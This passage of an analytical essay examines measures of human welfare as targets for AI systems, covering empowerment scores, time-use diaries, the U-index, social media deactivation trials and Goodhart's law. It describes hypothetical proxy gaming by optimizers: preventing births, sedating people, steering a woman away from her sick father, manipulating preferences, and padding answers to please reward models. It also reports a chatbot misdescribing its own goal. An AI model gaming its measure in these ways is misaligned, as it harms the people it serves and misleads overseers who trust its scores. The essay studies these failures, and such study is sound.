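If the AI system counted only living people, it would score better when someone died, and it would have a reason to prevent births. Suppose each of the two people can attain eight goals, one of which is having a child. If the AI system expects them to have the child, it can score 1.81 by removing that option, which leaves each of them with seven goals. It would score only 1.42 if a third person grew up with as much power as they have.

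Heitzig and Potham's formula adds up a fixed set of people and has no rule for births and deaths. They say only that issues of population ethics are likely to arise "in very large contexts", but the table shows that they arise with just two people. Keeping the dead in the set with zero bits would give the AI system a strong reason to keep people alive. Including in advance people who might be born, also with zero bits, would reverse the problem with births, because every child who grew up would raise the total, and the AI system might press people to have children they didn't want.

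Adding years lowers the score, as adding people does. Two years with a total of 2 each have a combined score of 1, but if the world ended after the first year, the score would be 2. Heitzig and Potham's button example avoids this problem because the robot stays destroyed and people go on living without its help in every later period. A developer would have to make every future in the AI system's model last equally long, including those in which nobody was left alive.

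Human power may work better as a limit on an AI system's actions than as its goal. Jobst Heitzig instructed a chatbot to increase human empowerment but not to maximize it, and reports that the chatbot often told people it was trying to maximize empowerment. He would prefer a fixed decision procedure that first rules out any action with more than a small chance of reducing total human power, then chooses among the remaining actions by other standards, such as honesty and helpfulness. Such a system would have no reason to accumulate wallpapers for their own sake, but it could still use them to offset the loss of someone's choice of job. If it stopped counting people when they died, it could also let them die without breaking the rule.

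## Measuring how people spend their time

Statisticians who measure time use only have to find out what people did, whereas an AI system that aims to increase human power has to estimate what people could do. The statisticians can also check the answers against a fixed total, because everyone has 24 hours a day. A government can make GDP look larger by overstating improvements in quality, and a company can raise the value people put on its product by shutting down the alternatives, but neither can change that total. If people spend more time on one activity, they have to spend less on something else, and a full record of their day will include both changes.

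Time surveys also count both paid and unpaid work. A survey includes an hour a nurse spends with an elderly patient, an hour his daughter spends looking after him, and an hour they spend playing cards, while GDP includes only the first. Coyle and Nakamura, in *Time Use, Productivity, and Household-centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy*, also suggest asking people how much time, rather than money, they would give up for something, because everyone has the same amount of time. This would reduce the advantage of the rich but not remove it, since someone who can pay a cleaner and a driver has more free hours than a single parent with two jobs.

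### Households as producers

In 1965 the American economist Gary Becker argued that households, like firms, use inputs to produce things. For example, a household combines food and time to produce a meal (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, *National Time Accounting*, 2009). The full price of the meal is what the food cost plus the value of the time, which Becker took to be what the cook could have earned by working instead.

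We can use this to tell when people gain by doing a job at home with free software. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for a contract and takes an hour of the client's time, while drafting it with a chatbot is free but takes the client five hours.

| | Fee | Time | Full price for someone earning $30 an hour | Full price for someone earning $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $300 | 1 hour | $330 | $400 |
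| Chatbot | $0 | 5 hours | $150 | $500 |

The lower earner is $180 better off with the chatbot, and the higher earner is $100 worse off. In both cases, a $300 fee drops out of the national accounts.

Companies can also shift work onto customers who never asked for it. At self-checkouts, one of Coyle and Nakamura's examples, shoppers scan the goods that a cashier used to scan. The shop's productivity rises, but part of the gain comes from customers' unpaid work. Online banking also moved work to customers, but it saved them from queueing.

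An unpaid hour is harder to value than the contract example suggests. According to Coyle and Nakamura, Britain's Office for National Statistics uses the person's own wage, as Becker did, while the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the wage of household workers. If a consultant who earns $100 an hour spends an hour cleaning her kitchen, the hour is worth $100 under the British method and perhaps $20 under the American one. Automation would undermine both methods, because people without jobs have no wage, and cheap cleaning robots would push down cleaners' wages.

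Becker's simplest model also assumes that work is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If a gardener earns $20 and gets $5 worth of enjoyment from each hour of work, she gives up $25 worth of benefits when she takes an hour off, so her free time must be worth more to her than her wage. Coyle and Nakamura suggest asking workers what they would want to be paid for an extra hour in a "neutral" job, one that takes some concentration but isn't stressful.

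One proposal is for statistics offices to record how people feel during each activity as well as how long they spend on it, in experimental accounts that might eventually express the result in money. Suppose a man spends three hours a day on chores, which he rates 3 out of 10, and five hours on leisure, which he rates 7. Multiplying hours by ratings gives 9 + 35 = 44. If software saves him an hour of chores and he adds it to his leisure, the total rises to 6 + 42 = 48. But if his leisure also becomes duller, so that he rates it 6, the total falls to 6 + 36 = 42, although a record of only his hours would show an improvement.

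### Asking people about yesterday

Researchers usually collect data on time use with a time diary, in which a person lists what she did the previous day, when, where and with whom. The American Time Use Survey does this by interview and divides the day into 15-minute intervals.

Some early researchers asked people how much they enjoyed each activity in general. Krueger and his co-authors asked 252 women in Texas similar questions and compared the answers with diaries in which 909 working women in Texas rated their feelings during each part of the previous day. Among 13 activities, looking after children ranked second for enjoyment in the general answers but ninth in the diaries. Socialising after work rose from seventh to first. People asked about their children in general may describe how they think a parent should feel.

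Ideally, researchers would prompt people at random moments and ask how they feel right then, but this is expensive. Krueger and Stone compared this method with diaries, in which people recall the day afterwards, using the same 168 workers. The share of time in which unpleasant feelings dominated was 12.6 percent when the workers answered on the spot and 11.2 percent when they used diaries. The two methods agreed less well about particular moments, with a correlation of 0.54, so diaries are better for describing groups and activities than for describing how one person felt at a given moment.

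### The U-index

The U-index is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. If someone is awake for 16 hours and feels more stressed, sad or in pain than happy for four of them, their U-index is 4/16, or 25 percent.

In 2006 the polling company Gallup telephoned 3,982 Americans for Krueger and colleagues. Interviewers took each person through the previous day and asked them to rate each feeling from 0 to 6 during three randomly chosen 15-minute intervals. The overall U-index was 18.6 percent, but it varied widely between activities.

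| Activity | U-index |
|---|---|
| Caring for adults | 33.8% |
| Education | 32.3% |
| Paid work | 26.9% |
| Housework | 24.0% |
| Travel | 20.7% |
| Watching television | 18.1% |
| Caring for children | 15.6% |
| Socialising | 13.5% |
| Sport and exercise | 7.4% |

(The figure for adult care comes from only 67 intervals.)

The U-index needs only a ranking of feelings within each person. Suppose one commuter rates her stress 5 and her happiness 4, while a more reserved commuter rates his stress 2 and his happiness 1. Comparing their ratings would make her seem both more stressed and happier than him, perhaps only because she uses larger numbers. The U-index counts both journeys as unpleasant because each commuter rates stress above happiness, which would still be true if he doubled all his ratings. It requires only that each person use the scale the same way for good and bad feelings.

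The economist William Nordhaus objected that even this assumes too much, because feelings have no natural zero or unit, so nobody can say that a pain is stronger than a pleasure. In their *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) give the example of a jogger who reports a lot of pain but even more happiness. If he can tell that one hill hurts more than another, they see no reason he couldn't also tell whether the run was more pleasant than painful. This seems right for most moments, though in some the pain and pleasure must be too close to rank.

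The ranking depends on which feelings are on the list. The 2006 survey asked about happiness, interest, tiredness, stress, sadness and pain, but the index used only happiness, stress, sadness and pain. Adding boredom as another unpleasant feeling could have raised the index but not lowered it, and people might often be bored in an economy where machines do most of the work.

### What AI has done to people's time so far

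In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used records of American households' web browsing on home computers from 2021 to 2024 to estimate how ChatGPT affects browsing. Households that spent more of their time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on sites it could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and homework sites, were more likely to take it up later. The estimate uses only the differences in take-up that this earlier browsing predicts. A simple comparison of ChatGPT users with everyone else could mislead, because someone who has just lost her job might both start using ChatGPT and spend more time on job sites.

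Blank and colleagues compared 2024 with 2022 in about 43,000 households and estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold. This estimate is very imprecise, since the published statistics imply a 95 percent range from about 1.1 to 18. Time on productive tasks, such as shopping, studying and looking for work, hardly changed. They conclude that households finish productive tasks faster and use the time they save for leisure. They couldn't observe how much households got done, so they used a model of how people divide their time, which implies that adopters became 76 to 176 percent more efficient at productive tasks online.

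However, total browsing on these computers also rose about 3.5-fold, while productive browsing stayed the same. The extra leisure browsing must therefore have replaced activities the records don't cover, perhaps television, sleep or phone use. If a teenager switched from watching videos on his phone to watching them on the family computer, the records would show more leisure browsing even though his leisure time hadn't changed.

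*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, reports a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers, 51.8 percent of whom said they had used generative AI for their jobs at some point. The 37.4 percent who had used it in the previous week estimated that it cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers surveyed, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, and a few saved more than 20 percent.

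Users mostly spent the time they saved on leisure at work, which helps explain why the savings didn't show up in their output. The share of their work time spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points. The savings are based on people's own estimates of how long their tasks would have taken without AI, which are easy to get wrong.

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in diaries from the American Time Use Survey that greater exposure to AI was associated with longer working hours. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks, then compared 2023 with 2022. Relative to workers at the 25th percentile of the ranking, those at the 75th worked 3.75 more hours a week after ChatGPT's release and had 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The researchers also analysed diaries from 2004 to 2023 with a measure of exposure based on AI patents.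 There the gap in work was 2.25 hours a week, or 1.15 when they looked only at changes within occupations. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing and socialising.

Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why a tool that saves time might lengthen the working day. If AI lets a worker produce more in an hour, she or her employer has more to gain from her working longer. AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor staff, and hours rose more during the pandemic in remote jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, workers with little bargaining power can't insist on taking the gains as free time.

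An extra 3.75 hours is a surprisingly large effect for 2023. A Pew survey that Blank and colleagues cite found that only 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT at work by that July. Even if use was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each additional user would have had to work 15 hours longer to account for the whole gap. Competition could also have lengthened the hours of people who didn't use ChatGPT, but some of the gap may come from other changes in office work that year.

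All three results can still be true, because the researchers measured different hours and compared them with different things.

| | Hours they measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Browsing on US home computers | Households more and less likely to adopt ChatGPT | More leisure browsing, same productive time |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | Active work in Korea | The same workers' tasks without AI | 3.8% less among recent users |
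| Jiang and colleagues | The whole day in the US | Occupations more and less exposed to AI | 3.75 more hours of work a week |

One person could fit all three. Suppose an insurance clerk works 40 hours a week, and AI saves her an hour and a half on her usual reports. She spends half an hour of that reading the news at her desk. Her manager notices how quickly the reports arrive and gives her four hours of new ones, so she is at work for 43 hours. In the evening she plans a holiday with a chatbot in half the usual time, then plays a computer game. In a survey, she would truthfully say that AI saves her time, while her diary would show a longer week. We can't tell from her hours alone whether she is better off, because that depends on what she earns for the extra work and how she feels while doing it.

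### Chosen leisure and unwanted idleness

A retired teacher and a teacher who has just lost his job may both write "watched television, 2 to 5 p.m." in their time diaries. Coyle and Nakamura call unemployment a bad, forced kind of "leisure", partly because people without work can't afford many of the things that make free time enjoyable. If automation removed most jobs, a measure that counted hours of leisure would rise by the same amount whether people welcomed the change or hated it.

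Asking how people feel during each activity doesn't fully solve this. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2010) compared employed and unemployed people in Germany. As in other surveys, the unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, and they also felt worse than employed people during similar activities. But with each activity weighted by how long it lasted, the two groups felt equally good over the day, because the unemployed spent no time working, which people enjoy less than most other activities.

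The same thing can happen with the U-index. Suppose a woman spends eight hours a day at work, where 27 percent of her time is unpleasant, and eight waking hours elsewhere, where 13 percent is. Her U-index is 20 percent. If she loses her job and worry raises the unpleasant share of her free time from 13 to 20 percent, her U-index stays at 20 percent even though her free time has become worse.

*Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) used British diaries from 2014 and 2015 and found no clear difference in how employed and unemployed people felt during the same kinds of activities. An earlier draft had reported that the unemployed enjoyed most activities less, so this finding seems sensitive to the method of analysis. In both versions, the unemployed spent more of the day on activities people enjoy. In American data, by contrast, Krueger and colleagues found a significantly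 higher U-index among the unemployed, who were particularly sad while looking for work and watching television.

Hoang and Knabe's research, described in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that most unemployed people can enjoy their days but suffer when someone asks them to reflect on their lives. An unemployed man may want to support his family or be useful to someone, and a pleasant afternoon doesn't give him either. So the life satisfaction question may not exaggerate the harm, even if it reminds people of something they rarely think about. A government that relied on daily feelings alone could conclude that mass unemployment had done people very little harm.

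Survey designers could ask whether people would rather have been working at the time. Krueger and colleagues suggest asking whether people consider a particular use of their time meaningful or a waste. The retired teacher and the unemployed one might then give different answers about the same television programme.

### More leisure on paper

Although an optimizer can't add hours to the day, it can change what people do with them. If its score is hours of leisure, it can design products that are hard to put down, such as a video app that starts the next episode before the viewer has decided whether to watch it. Economists have sometimes treated time spent on a leisure activity as a sign of how much people enjoy it. By that standard, a recipe site that hides the ingredients at the end of a ten-minute video is better than one that lists them at the top. (In experiments covered in the next section,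 people who quit Facebook got some of those hours back.)

An optimizer that minimised hours of work would rush tasks that people should do slowly. Coyle and Nakamura point out that faster is better for routine services such as payroll, but that good childcare and intensive-care nursing may take more time. A hospital that halved the time nurses spend with each patient could report that its productivity had doubled, even if care got worse.

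Relabelling activities is even easier. Cooking is a chore for some people and a hobby for others, so an agency could add millions of hours to the national leisure total by reclassifying it as leisure. Labels matter just as much online. Blank and colleagues used a language model to sort 160,000 websites into productive, leisure and mixed use, and checked its answers against their own labels for the 70 most visited. The model labelled YouTube, which took up 13.6 percent of all browsing time in 2021, as mixed use. Leisure sites, excluding pornography, took up about 12 percent. If the model had labelled YouTube as leisure, that figure would have more than doubled with no change in how people spent their time.

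Optimizing for a lower U-index would discourage activities that are unpleasant now but bring benefits later or help someone else, such as education and caring for adults, which have the highest scores in the table. If a woman watches television instead of visiting her sick father, her U-index will probably fall. An AI companion could encourage this by telling her, truthfully, that she always seems happier after an evening at home.

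The index also records which feeling is strongest but ignores how strong it is. An optimizer would therefore trade two hours of mild stress for one hour of agony. Relieving severe pain wouldn't improve the index unless the pain fell below the person's level of happiness.

Sedation would lower the index too. Suppose a man rates his stress 4 and his happiness 3 for an hour, and a tranquilliser reduces them to 1 and 2. The hour now counts as pleasant, although he is less happy than before. With a stronger dose he might rate every feeling 0 all day, and his U-index would be zero because no unpleasant feeling would exceed his happiness. A drug that put people to sleep would also lower the index. If the woman with four unpleasant hours out of 16 slept through two of them, her U-index would fall from 25 percent to 2/14, or about 14 percent.

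Some people in pain would be better off with the drug, so a fall in the index after sedation can reflect a real improvement. Statisticians could also publish average happiness, which would fall if people felt nothing. Krueger and colleagues write that they would not expect governments to aim to minimise the U-index. They meant it to draw attention to groups and activities that deserve a closer look, such as people who spend their days caring for a sick relative.

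## Do choices reveal welfare? The evidence from social media

A woman who visits her sick father instead of watching television will probably have a less pleasant evening. Economists who measure consumer surplus or the value of a statistical life would still take her choice as evidence that the visit was better for her, all things considered. They call this method "revealed preference". Surveys, time diaries and capability measures don't rely on it, so their results can contradict it.

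Social media is the best test so far of whether choices reveal welfare, because it is free, billions of people use it, and researchers have measured its value in several ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much people would need to be paid to give up digital goods, and concluded that these goods have brought large gains in wellbeing. But if people feel better after giving one up, either their choices or their reported feelings are a poor guide to their welfare.

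### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 61 percent who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

Leaving the platform freed about an hour a day. Those who left said they spent less time online, even on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. They also reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. The improvement was about 25 to 40 percent of what people usually gain from therapy.

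After the four weeks, the researchers asked how much these people would want for another month away. The median was about $86. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, asks why anyone would demand $86 to have another good month. People may have stayed close to their earlier answer out of habit, or they may have missed a small improvement or not connected it with leaving Facebook. In either case, $86 overstates Facebook's value to them. But they may have thought that news and contact with friends were worth a little more anxiety, in which case $86 could be right and the mood questions an incomplete measure of their welfare. An early abstract of the study described people's overvaluation of Facebook as "likely minor" relative to the total surplus, which is true only if the answers people gave after their month away were sound.

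The experiment also excluded the people who valued Facebook most. The 39 percent who asked for $102 or more contribute at least $40 to the average valuation (0.39 × $102), and nobody knows whether they would have felt better without Facebook.

### A trial with 35,000 people

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report a far larger trial with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered 27 percent of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so everyone knew what it was like to leave. Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

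Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of these three answers, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Seven earlier trials, most of them much smaller, had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

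Participants in the trial mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined, and those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The trial therefore largely compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If those are about equally bad for people, switching between them will make little difference to how people feel. That possibility weakens the reading in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the trial showed little evidence that social media hurts its users.

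Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the study. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes plans for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, expected data collection to run throughout 2026.

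### What students would pay for everyone to leave

All these trials paid people to leave while their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also asked American college students how they would value everyone leaving. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform on their own for four weeks, and then how much they would need if other participating students at their university were also asked to leave. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or want to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to leave. The table gives average answers from the researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

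| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need to be paid to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need to be paid to leave if others were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would need $55 to quit for a month while everyone else at her university stays, but she would pay $24 for a month in which nobody there uses it. If a month without TikTok for anyone counts as zero, her present life is worth −$24 and being the only one without TikTok is worth −$79. Staying is therefore $55 better than quitting alone, and a statistician who asks only about her own account will record a surplus of $55. Her willingness to accept (WTA) is high because other people's use of TikTok has made life without it worse. Sunstein compares this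 with going to a party that one wishes the host had cancelled.

Among users who wished the platform would disappear, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5 percent of the students would rather live without map apps, so general hostility to apps can't explain the results. Some students may, however, disapprove of how others spend their time on TikTok.

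A defender of revealed preference can accept these results, because the students were still making choices. But people normally get to decide only about their own accounts. Adding up the payment each person would want for quitting while others stay can therefore produce a large positive total for a product that makes its users worse off as a group.

The size of this effect is uncertain. According to a 2023 draft of the paper, the researchers told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of students at their university signed up, and for Instagram, students put the chance of this at about 45 percent on average. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile. About 60 percent of its users would pay for a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a shared break from TikTok, perhaps during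 exams, but not its permanent removal.

The students' fears are also hard to reconcile with the deactivation trials. If quitting Instagram while others stayed made people much worse off, those who did so in 2020 should have felt worse, but on average they felt slightly better or about the same. Students may overestimate what they would miss, or what they would miss may not affect their mood within six weeks.

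### Habit and self-control

People may also stay on a platform out of habit. Suppose a new user would give up an app for $10, but after a year of checking it every few minutes, she would want $60 because the first weeks without it would be so unpleasant. If she enjoys the app no more than before, the extra $50 measures how hard it is to quit, but a surplus survey would count it as a benefit.

Self-control is a separate problem. A student may decide at noon to go to bed at eleven, then watch videos until one. The two choices conflict, and an economist who uses choices to measure welfare has to decide which one reflects hers.

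Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for habit and self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some people to use social media less for a few weeks, and these people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Other participants could limit their own future screen time and used their phones less as a result, which suggests that they had trouble controlling themselves in the moment. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

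Lack of self-control probably doesn't explain most of the high valuations. A paid deactivation helps people stick to a decision, so someone who wanted to quit but kept failing should accept it for little or nothing. Yet about 90 percent of the students' valuations for leaving TikTok or Instagram while others stayed were positive. Habit and fear of missing out fit those answers better, unless many students didn't realise they had a self-control problem.

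In a national survey, Sunstein found that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $99 to give it up. People often want about twice as much to give up an ordinary good, such as a coffee mug, as they would pay for it. He suggests that some people regard social media as a waste of time even though they keep using it, and that others gave low answers in protest. He doesn't trust either figure as a measure of welfare.

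### The case for trusting choices

Those who trust choices can point out that the effects on mood are small. The average change in the 2025 study was equivalent to fewer than 4 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They can argue that a shift that size is too small to justify overruling millions of people's decisions about how to spend their evenings.

But an effect that is small in standard deviations can be large in money. Suppose leaving Facebook raised life satisfaction, which the trial didn't measure, by the same 0.06 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of about two points, that is 0.12 points. The UK Treasury values one point for one year at £13,000, so it would value this gain over four weeks at 0.12 × 4/52 × £13,000 = £120. Participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week, or $100 for four weeks. The benefit implied by the survey is therefore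 about as large as the loss implied by people's choices.

A better defence is that people care about things other than feeling good. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, and a citizen may reasonably accept some anxiety to know what her government is doing. A grandmother may want to see photographs of her grandchildren even if they make her sad that she lives far away. Mood surveys will miss these other concerns, and life satisfaction surveys may capture only part of them.

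Overriding people's choices also imposes one group's wishes on another. If 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, the other 40 percent would not, and some of them may have found friends there whom they couldn't find on campus. Bursztyn and his colleagues would rather restrict the features that make people afraid of being left out than rely on a general ban. Restricting features would at least let people who like the platform keep it.

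### When the seller shapes the preference

Respect for people's choices is harder to defend when the seller has influenced those choices. Companies can gain by making it unpleasant not to own their products. In their 2023 draft, Bursztyn and his colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other brands of phone in green bubbles. Some teenagers dread being the green one in a group chat. The colour may make people willing to pay more for an iPhone, even though it doesn't make the phone any better at sending messages.

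According to a standard result in welfare economics, governments can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, provided certain conditions hold. One is that people have stable preferences by which to judge the outcome. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) studies what happens to this result when one agent can change what another wants. Perrier uses "manipulation externality" for an action that changes how someone else forms her preferences, when no price, compensation or legal right covers the change. People harmed by a factory's smoke can judge the damage by what they already wanted, but an app that changes what its users want also changes the standard by which they would judge it.

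The theory doesn't provide a way to detect harmful influence. Perrier defines a change in a person's preferences as harmless if it comes from her own learning or from public information, or if she still wouldn't swap what she has for anything else within her reach. By the last condition, the influence of the AI companion that talked a clerk out of wanting a promotion was harmless, because she now prefers the job she has. This definition suits Perrier's question of whether markets can sustain an outcome, but not the question of whether she is better off.

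Perrier's idea of a "welfare selector" is more useful here. It is a rule for which of an agent's preferences count in which circumstances, and Perrier wants it to depend on facts that the public can check. Perrier developed it for AI systems whose preferences vary with context, but people whose preferences change during the day need such a rule too. For social media, the rule might be to use the valuations people give after a month away, which in the Facebook experiment would mean using $86 instead of $100. Choosing a rule requires judging which of a person's conflicting preferences to trust, so economists who adopt one can no longer say that they are simply reporting what people want.

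### What carries over to AI

The warnings about surplus and correlations also apply to AI assistants and companions. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested what they would have found without randomising, by comparing heavy users with light ones or following the same people over time. These estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Most of the evidence on AI companions comes from similar comparisons.

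The size of the mood effects probably doesn't carry over to AI assistants, because it depends on what people do instead. People who left Instagram opened other apps, whereas those who gave up AI assistants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment spent more time with other people. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample of 625 to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the lack of a significant change in broader wellbeing doesn't rule out an effect as small as Facebook's, which was 0.06.

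Collective traps seem less likely with AI companions, because a person who stops using one doesn't miss out on her friends' conversations. They could easily arise with AI assistants at work. Suppose ten people apply for one job and an AI tool improves every application equally. Each applicant still has a 1 in 10 chance, but anyone who stopped using the tool alone would fall behind. All ten might need to be paid a lot to stop alone, yet be willing to pay for everyone to stop. But AI also helps people do work that benefits others, such as writing a nurse's notes or running an engineer's safety checks. Even if workers said they wished the tools didn't exist, a survey of workers alone would leave out the benefits to patients and passengers.

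Companions have a more direct way of shaping what people want. A social media company chooses what to show its users, but a companion can argue with them, remember what persuaded them last time, and tell them it will miss them. No trial has yet measured how far this changes people's preferences. (Companies that train AI systems on users' ratings can produce similar behaviour without intending it, as the next section explains.)

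Skills matter much more for AI than for social media. A short trial would cover only the first weeks without a chatbot, when people who have lost skills struggle most. After three months, they might write as well as they ever did.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn much more by randomly withdrawing AI tools for about three months and measuring four things in the same people: the payment they would require to give up the tools (their willingness to accept, or WTA), their life satisfaction and mood, how they spend their time, and what they can do with and without the tools. Some participants would lose access alone, while elsewhere whole offices, school classes or groups of friends would lose it together. Before and after the withdrawal, researchers would ask participants their WTA for giving up the tools alone and for giving them up along with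 everyone in their group. AI companions and work assistants would need separate trials.

The four measures would help distinguish explanations that look the same in a surplus survey, because in every row of this table users would demand a high price to leave while others stayed.

| If the reason is that | WTA after three months away | Satisfaction while away | Skills without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
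| The tool improves people's lives | Still high | Falls | Little change |
| People have become dependent on it | Falls | Falls at first, then recovers | Improve |
| People are caught in a collective trap | High to leave alone, negative for everyone to leave | Rises mainly when whole groups leave | Little change |
| People value something other than satisfaction | Still high | Rises or stays the same | Little change |

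More than one explanation will probably apply to many people. The time diaries would show what they did instead. If someone gave up a companion and spent her evenings on TikTok, her mood would reflect both changes.

Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would take roughly 15,600 people, about 25 times as many as detecting the effect Zhao and colleagues planned for, which was five times as large. Paying half of them the same $40 a week for twelve weeks would cost about $3.7 million. That is very little compared with Americans' surplus from AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate at $172 billion a year. But on the curve fitted to their survey, about a quarter of users would refuse $160 a month, and those users account for most of the surplus. Researchers would have to pay some of them far more to avoid repeating the Facebook experiment's mistake of studying only people who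 could easily leave.

Enforcing the withdrawal would also be difficult now that companies build AI into search engines, phones and office software. Researchers could block chatbots and AI companions but probably not every built-in AI feature.

Before asking people what they would want for another three months, researchers should tell them how mood, time use and test scores had changed among those who left. This would reduce the chance that people wanted the tool back only because they hadn't noticed its effects on them. Some might still want it back, even knowing that people like them were more content without it. The tool would then count as a benefit if welfare means getting what one wants on reflection, but not if it means being satisfied with one's life, and more data on the same people wouldn't settle which definition to use.

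## What happens when a welfare measure becomes a target

Even if everyone agreed that welfare meant life satisfaction, training an AI system to raise life satisfaction scores might not make anyone's life better. Supporters of making a welfare measure a target for governments and AI systems can point out that governments have pursued GDP growth for decades, and that people in most countries have become healthier as well as richer. Sceptics such as Frey and Gallus reply that a measure works only while nobody has much to gain by distorting it. Both could be right, because a measure may track welfare under weak optimization, such as a ministry comparing five policies, but not under strong optimization, such as an AI system comparing five million.

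### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the problems covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds. The mildest is regressional failure. Every measure contains some error, so the option with the highest score probably has both a high true value and an error that raises its score. Better data reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Extremal failure happens when an optimizer pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. For example, in the town that paid for translations, spending stopped tracking value once the price fell below $5.

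Causal failure happens when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Pupils' grades usually reflect what they have learned, but a teacher who alters the grades teaches them nothing. AI developers have a similar problem with reward models, which they train to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length itself, and a chatbot trained on its scores will pad its answers.

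In adversarial failure, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them in response. More data about cobras would not have helped, because the breeders would have supplied whatever the officials counted.

### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a council scores many possible versions of its advice chatbot by how much each improves users' lives. The average version has a true gain of zero, and the unit is the standard deviation of the true gains. Each score is the true gain plus an error, which is independent of the gain and equally spread out. If gains and errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

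average true gain = score × variance of gains ÷ (variance of gains + variance of errors) = score ÷ 2

On average, half of a high score is therefore error, but the council should still choose the version with the highest score. Among 1,000 versions, that one would score about 4.6 and have a true gain of about 2.3. Among a million, it would score about 6.9 and have a true gain of about 3.4. Testing more versions finds a better chatbot, even though the score overstates its benefit by more.

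This changes if extreme errors are more common. The last column of the table uses errors with the same variance but a fatter tail, so that an error above 6 turns up about once in 1,000 versions instead of once in a billion. (The density of an error x is 2 ÷ [π(1 + x²)²].)

| Score | Average true gain with normal errors | Average true gain with fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
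| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fat-tailed measure is at least as good as the other up to a score of about 3, so a council that tested it on ordinary chatbots would have no reason to worry. Above that, a higher score means a smaller gain, because a huge error is more likely than a huge gain to have produced the score. If the council searched a million versions, the highest-scoring one would typically score over 60 and have a true gain of about 0.06, hardly better than a version picked at random.

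*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result for errors that follow a power law with a fatter tail than the goal's. In that case, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that selecting more and more strongly on a score with fat-tailed errors brings the average true value back to where it started. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true value, stronger selection keeps raising the true value as long as there is more to gain.

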